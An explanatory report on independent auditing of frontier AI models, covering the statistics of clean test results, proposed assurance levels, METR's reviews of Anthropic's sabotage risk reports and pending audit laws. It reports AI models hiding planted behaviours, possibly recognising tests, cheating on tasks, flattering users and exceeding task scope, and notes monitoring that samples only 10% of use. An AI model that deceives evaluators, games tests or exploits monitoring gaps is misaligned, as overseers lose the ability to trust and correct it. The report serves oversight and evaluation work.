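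The evaluator can give a range or merge two categories in the rare cases where even these counts reveal something the developer wants withheld. If the contract forbids any statement of this kind, the evaluator should refuse to publish a reassuring conclusion, because readers would take the missing evidence to mean there were no problems.

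## Judging whether a result is strong enough to act on

A report that discloses every redaction can still be weak evidence. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on what it claims, how often the test would find a real fault, what the evaluator stood to gain, what the evaluator could see, and whether other evidence independently supports the claim.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose 20% of new models have a serious fault, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. A test finds the fault in 60% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. These numbers are invented.

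Of 1,000 models, 200 have the fault and 800 are sound. The test raises an alarm on 120 of the faulty models and misses 80. It also raises an alarm on 40 sound models and clears 760. So 840 models get a clean report, and 80 of them have the fault. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

chance of a fault after a clean report = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 9.5%

The table changes one assumption at a time.

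| What the reader learns | Faulty models with this result | Sound models with this result | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| A clean report from an evaluator that suppresses 30% of its alarms | 116 | 772 | 13% |
| A clean report from a test that finds only 20% of faults | 160 | 760 | 17% |
| An alarm | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| An alarm from a hostile rival that raises false alarms on 20% of sound models | 120 | 160 | 43% |
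| Two clean reports with independent errors | 32 | 722 | 4% |

One clean report lowers the chance that a model has the fault from 20% to about 10%. A single clean report could lower it to 1% only if the test found about 96% of faults.

In this example, a weak test does more harm than a moderately dishonest evaluator. The evaluator would have to suppress about two-thirds of its alarms before its clean report became as uninformative as one from the weak test. The quality of a test often matters more than who paid for it, though readers tend to ask about the funding first.

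An evaluator's motive affects the reliability of its clean reports and its alarms differently. A lenient evaluator's clean reports deserve less trust, but its alarm still means a 75% chance of a fault, because it hides true and false alarms at the same rate. A hostile rival's alarm is much weaker evidence, but it still more than doubles the chance of a fault, to 43%. If a neutral evaluator then repeats the test with the original error rates, and its errors are independent of the rival's, a second alarm raises the chance to 90% and a clean result lowers it to 24%.

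A second clean report helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first report's. If the second test misses every fault the first one missed, and raises the same false alarms, the chance of a fault stays at 9.5%. If it finds 20% of the faults the first one missed, the chance falls only to about 8%. Two evaluators can miss the same faults without knowing it, for instance because the model recognises both tests.

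A test can find a smaller share of faults when access is limited or when the test doesn't measure what the claim is about. For example, a test of hacking skill might flag 5% of the models that sabotage research and 5% of those that don't. If the chance of sabotage was 20% before that test, it would still be 20% after a clean report.

Readers can also reasonably disagree about how likely a model is to have the fault before it is tested. Someone who thinks half of all new models have it will put the chance that this one does at 30% after the same clean report. An evaluator should therefore publish its error rates as well as its verdict, so that each reader can do this calculation.

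### How low the chance has to be

Whether a 9.5% chance of a fault is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that delaying a release costs *D*, that releasing a faulty model costs *H*, and that a delay would let the developer find and repair the fault. If *p* is the chance of a fault, delay is the better choice when

*pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*

If releasing a faulty model would do 20 times as much harm as a delay, the developer should wait whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. It would then need two independent clean reports before releasing. If the fault were only annoying and did twice as much harm as a delay, the threshold would be 50%, and even the hostile rival's alarm would not justify waiting.

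### Finding out how good a test is

Evaluators rarely know what share of faults their tests find, because nobody has a list of the faults in a real model. They can estimate it by testing models with planted faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models would not admit to these behaviours when asked. The researchers then built an AI agent to investigate the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts.

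The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted each behaviour. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations. More effective training not to confess also made the behaviours harder to find.

A test therefore has no single detection rate. One that finds 60% of planted faults may find far fewer of those that arise by accident in ordinary training. A measured rate on planted faults is still useful, though, and a test that misses most of them probably can't support a report that a model has no faults. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so an evaluator could try its method on them before examining a developer's new model.

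### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing.

| Level | Time and access | What a good result can support | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
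| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, its reasoning, filters on and off, some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; staff who ignore written rules |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules where the auditor looked | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
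| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | The company keeps to agreed limits even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

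The levels apply to companies because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company that made it. The auditor may examine the best-behaved of a developer's models, or the company may change a filter after the test. Parts that are safe alone can be dangerous together, as when a cautious model is built into an agent that runs for hours. A company can also protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

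*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. These are small sums for the leading developers, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

#### What current practice reaches

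Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, so their tests did not reach level 1, which the proposal calls "the peak of current practices". The proposal counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. Fortune (2026) and The Decoder both described level 1 as roughly what AI companies already allow, which overstates the access most outside tests had.

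The embedded arrangements of late 2026 go further. METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI come close to level 2, though Apollo's covers only the agreed claims. Neither reaches level 3, which requires the right to examine anything. Transluce's pilot is probably too short for level 2, which takes months.

#### Objections to the levels

A level measures how thorough an audit was, but readers may mistake it for a grade of the company's safety. Auditors could complete a level 2 audit and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Computer security has the same problem with assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly someone has tested a product but don't directly measure how secure it is. Auditors could reduce the confusion by always giving the level and the conclusion in the same sentence.

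The levels also have no error rates. The calculation above requires the share of faults that a level 2 audit would find, and nobody has measured it. Time and access are poor substitutes for that figure. Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access adds a lot in some audits and little in others. The scheme would be more useful if auditors at each level had to show how many planted faults their methods catch.

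By the proposal's own account, levels 1 and 2 are more likely to catch honest mistakes than fraud, while level 3 looks very difficult today and level 4 looks infeasible. Relying on the levels now within reach therefore means assuming that the company is not trying to deceive its auditors. That assumption may be fair for a company that volunteers, but it is weakest when the stakes are highest, such as when a bad result would delay a share sale.

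Some of the people behind the scheme may also gain from it. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit from better information about AI risks, and two of the proposal's many authors work there. Others work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could carry out the audits. According to The Decoder, employees of leading AI companies have also donated to AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor, which removes part of the conflict. Readers can also check the scheme's reasoning for themselves.

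### How METR agreed with Anthropic and disputed its reasons

An evaluator's verdict is separate from its opinion of the developer's argument. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR gives both by rating the reasoning behind each important claim and stating whether it agrees with the claim.

In its 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but it disputed part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic maintained that the models could not reliably hide their reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything down. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed with the conclusion because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor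 ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

The disagreements were larger in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |
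| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

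The last three rows show that a clean result can be weak evidence. METR accepted that Anthropic's tests had found nothing, but it was unsure they would have caught a model that was hiding something. It suspected that the model could recognise the artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

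Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, covered 10% of use, so it would miss a single bad act at least nine times in ten. METR recommended raising the coverage to nearly 100%.

Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

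#### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not do dangerous research by itself rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

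METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explained why the employee survey was weak evidence. The most reassuring answer available to employees was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought 1%. The follow-up conversations might have pushed people towards more reassuring answers, though METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out. METR also argued that a model could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree long before it completely replaced any researcher, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

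METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported it and there were no public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR had used similar evidence in March, when it wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

This was a reasonable way to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, but a developer could not have used it before the release. Public use provides evidence only after the decision to release a model, and it provides none about a model that stays inside the company. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence against sabotage, since successful sabotage is hard to notice. A developer would need better evidence of its own for the next model.

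Anthropic had the right to veto both of the 2026 reviews. That is a reason to trust METR's agreement with Anthropic a little less, but not to doubt the criticisms, since Anthropic let them through.

### How long a result stays valid

METR published its review of the survey on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had already issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. METR stated that its review did not apply to that model, so even when the review was published, it could not be used to judge Anthropic's most capable model.

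Ratings can also change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed. It revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks, which had been too favourable for months because the safeguards did not work as the company believed.

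Even if each update to a model is probably harmless, the risks add up. Suppose that a clean report has lowered the chance of a fault to 9.5%, and that each later update has a 3% chance of introducing one. After *n* updates, the chance of a fault is

1 − 0.905 × 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>

After four updates the figure is back to about 20%, its level before the test. The 3% is invented, and some updates will repair faults. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which is enough time for several updates. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November, results about their abilities presumably go out of date faster.

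A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability goes out of date sooner than a finding that it has one. Once an evaluator has shown that a model can write a working cyberattack, that stays true of the model, but if the evaluator fails to get one, somebody may succeed next month with better tools and the same model. METR similarly thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with an expensive enough scaffold. Tendencies are different because further training can remove a bad one or create one, so they need to be tested again after any further training.

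A result can stop being valid because of something another company does. Anthropic's reports list conditions under which their conclusions also cover later models. One condition in the 2025 report was that no other major AI developer uses Claude widely with weaker safeguards. If one did, it might be easier for Claude to sabotage research there. METR noticed that the 2026 report had dropped this condition.

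*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking each thing as often as it changes:

- how the company makes decisions and handles incidents, once or twice a year
- training runs, releases and serious incidents, whenever they happen
- filters, tools and the behaviour of the public API, continuously and automatically

The proposal would also attach conditions to every certificate, such as the model's version and its safety settings. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that stops meeting the requirements already has to get its approval amended. But AI companies change their products far more often, and according to the proposal, there is no consensus yet on how big a change should trigger a new review. Until there is, an evaluator can at least put an expiry date on its report and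 list the changes that would end its validity sooner.

### A checklist for readers

1. **Claim.** Write down in one sentence what the report claims, including the model's version and settings. If your decision concerns a different system, the result may not help you.
2. **Power.** Find out how often the test catches faults that someone has planted. If nobody knows, don't let a clean report change your mind much.
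3. **Motive.** Ask whether the evaluator gains more from good news or from bad news, and discount whichever it prefers.
4. **Access.** List what the evaluator could not see. Consider whether the conclusion would survive if the missing evidence were bad.
5. **Reasoning.** Check whether the evaluator accepts the developer's argument or only its conclusion, and whether its own evidence was available before the release.
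6. **Independence.** Count a second report in full only if it used different methods and had different blind spots.
7. **Date.** Look for changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards since the test.
8. **Stakes.** Compare the remaining chance of a fault with the cost of waiting. If the decision is close, pay for another independent test first.

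## Making sure that a finding leads to action

An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but under most of the arrangements described so far, the developer decides whether to delay the release or repair the safeguard. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

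### What can bind a developer

Before a test is run, a developer can promise what it will do if the test gives a certain result. For example, it could agree not to release a model that attempts sabotage in more than 5% of test runs. Making this promise early is easier than accepting a bad result a week before launch, when people are looking for reasons to dismiss it.

The promise has to cover the details of the test. Suppose the test has 100 runs and the model passes if it attempts sabotage in five or fewer. A model that attempts sabotage 8% of the time would still pass about 18% of the time by luck. If the developer could run the test three times and keep the best result, that chance would rise to about 45%. The two sides should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and let someone other than the developer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. In November, METR thought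 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, but METR had no power to declare this.

A company's board can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving boards the full, unredacted reports. But directors also want the company to succeed, and managers can bypass a safety board. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

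Customers and insurers can require an audit before doing business with a developer. The same proposal recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If ordinary policies excluded these risks, a developer would need separate cover, and the insurer could ask for an audit first. Audit requirements are harder to maintain when one model is much better than the rest, because a customer that badly wants it may drop the requirement.

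Public pressure can work within days, but only on behaviour that the public sees, so it cannot correct a model that a company uses only internally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its in-house testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users complained about the model's flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update a few days later. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

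A regulator can act when the others don't, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

### Cases of action and inaction

The clearest successes are cases where developers fixed flaws that outside testers had found. OpenAI credits the American and British institutes with improving its systems. In September 2025, it reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI also said it had repaired its production safeguards after METR and Redwood reviewed its internal monitoring in summer 2026.

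OpenAI also revised its gpt-oss experiment on the advice of outside reviewers. This changed the evidence behind the release, but there is no sign that the release was ever in doubt.

Apollo advised against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4 that it tested, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff had noticed many of the same problems, so it is hard to say how much Apollo's advice contributed to the later fixes.

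There appears to be no public case of a leading developer cancelling a release because an outside evaluator objected. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, but that finding came from OpenAI's own tests.

Developers have also gone ahead with releases after hurried testing:

- In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.
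- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, so the model might be capable of more than METR had measured.
- Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public could already use it, according to Time. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, while Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

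None of these releases is known to have caused a disaster, but that is weak evidence that the testing was adequate. The public record also probably makes evaluators look more influential than they are, because a developer will readily announce that it fixed a flaw in one day, while advice it ignored usually becomes public only if someone leaks it.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Who picks the evaluator | What the developer must show | What follows a bad result |
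|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | The developer | Outside tests of serious risks, with two exceptions | The developer may not sell the model until it judges the risk acceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, but the auditor can have no financial interest in it | That it follows its own published safety framework | Publication of a summary and possible fines |
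| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed in September 2026) | Apparently the developer | Depends on the assessment | Apparently no power to stop a model |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | The developer, from licensed verifiers if it is very large | That its safeguards are adequate | A written response, fines and, in an emergency, suspension |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Outside assessment of its safety controls | No legal consequence |

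A serious weakness in all five cases is that the developer appears to choose its own evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models for *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers that the act covers. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

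The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of them. The developer also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although it has to send its reasoning and any outside reports to the EU's AI Office.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and order it to restrict or recall a model.

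#### Illinois and California

Illinois's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" (DLA Piper, 2026, quoting the law). The auditor checks whether the company follows its safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*).

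The company has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. According to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can seek them.

Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it is less useful if the promises are weak. Suppose a framework requires a yearly test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A company that releases three models in a year and tests only the first has kept its promise. The law does list subjects that a framework must address, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, so a developer can't publish an empty one.

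California's laws have so far dealt with the supply of evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law appears to require developers to hire an evaluator. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

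#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The July text has two tiers. A *large* developer is one that has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, and it could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

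A *very large* developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and not only whether the company keeps its promises. It would report at least every six months, and the rest would follow a timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first.
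2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it will carry out the recommended repairs.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier says whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

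The July text leaves a gap between an ordinary fault and an emergency. It would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its response, but it has no separate fine for a developer that says openly that it won't make a recommended repair. The government could order another assessment, but it could suspend the model only once the risk was imminent. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

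The fines would also take a much larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A developer at the threshold for the higher tier, $5 billion over three years, earns about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million fine would take more than a fifth of a day's revenue. For a developer that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would take less than 1%. For the largest companies, suspending a model is probably the only penalty in the bill that could outweigh the gain from an early launch.

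Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a 1% chance of a disaster costing $4 trillion counts as a loss of $40 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass. The people who would suffer the disaster might not be the ones who benefit. The bill also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Most of the problems OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025, such as models encouraging users' delusions, would fall outside that definition.

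Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. This gives verifiers a good incentive to look hard for problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable one to protect themselves. The bill would also shield them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That removes one reason to be careful, but without the protection a small nonprofit might not dare to do the work.

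The bill had not become law at the beginning of December. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The original version would have stopped states from imposing their own new audit duties, and the sponsors had Illinois's law in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her revised version would let stricter state laws stand.

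#### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored a bad audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but neither is a dependable penalty. Still, the signatories include companies that had shown less interest in outside evaluators than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the accord may at least give evaluators a chance to work with them.

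### The cost of opening up alone

A developer that lets outside evaluators test its models spends staff time on the testing, may have to delay a launch, and creates a record of its faults that could be used against it in court. A rival that allows no outside testing avoids all this, may win customers during the delay, and has fewer embarrassing findings to disclose.

A simple model shows how this can keep every company closed. Two developers each decide whether to open up. Opening up costs a developer *c*. It also brings *both* developers a benefit *b*, because a safer company makes a disaster that would hurt the whole industry less likely. If only one opens up, it loses business worth *s* to the other. The first developer's results are:

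| | Rival opens up | Rival stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| It opens up | 2*b* − *c* | *b* − *c* − *s* |
| It stays closed | *b* + *s* | 0 |

Staying closed is better by *c* + *s* − *b*, whatever the rival does. With the invented values *b* = 3, *c* = 4 and *s* = 2, the difference is 3. Both developers therefore stay closed and get 0, although each would get 2 if both opened up. A law that fined closed developers more than 3 would make opening up the better choice for each, and both would then get 2 instead of 0.

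If customers prefer a developer that has opened up, that developer gains business and *s* is negative. With *s* = −2, opening up becomes better by 1, and no law is necessary. Governments could encourage this by buying only from audited developers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access before any American law required it, which suggests that they expected to gain trust, hoped to influence future rules, or cared about safety for its own sake. We can't tell from the model which of these motives they had.

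### Voluntary arrangements or a legal duty

Voluntary arrangements are much faster than legislation. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators about nine weeks after Altman's promise, and METR was working inside Anthropic even sooner. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who favours a strong federal law, said at a panel on 1 December that he did not expect one within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

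They also leave room to change the tests as evaluators learn. A law that prescribed today's tests could keep evaluators using them even after models had learned to recognise the tests. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in light rules, but he is right that no one can clearly fail an audit that has no standard. Companies also have expertise that most legislatures lack, and a willing company may tell an evaluator things it would not volunteer to an inspector.

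The main advantage of a legal duty is that a developer can't withdraw from testing when it dislikes the findings. In a voluntary programme, the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to withdraw. A duty also applies equally to rivals, so a careful developer doesn't lose business for being careful. This may be partly why OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

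The developers' support is also a reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and companies that help write a rule may choose requirements they already meet. Bogen and her colleagues have warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by making it expensive for others to compete. The high revenue thresholds in Illinois and in the federal bill reduce this danger for small companies, but the rules may still require too little of large ones.

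A law could require access, independent selection of evaluators, a full report to the regulator and a deadline for repairs, and leave the test methods to evaluators, who could revise them every few months. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this on methods, since each verifier would propose its own in its licence application and could lose the licence if they became obsolete. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't require someone other than the developer to choose the verifier. Utah's lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors, so a state may try such a rule before Congress does.
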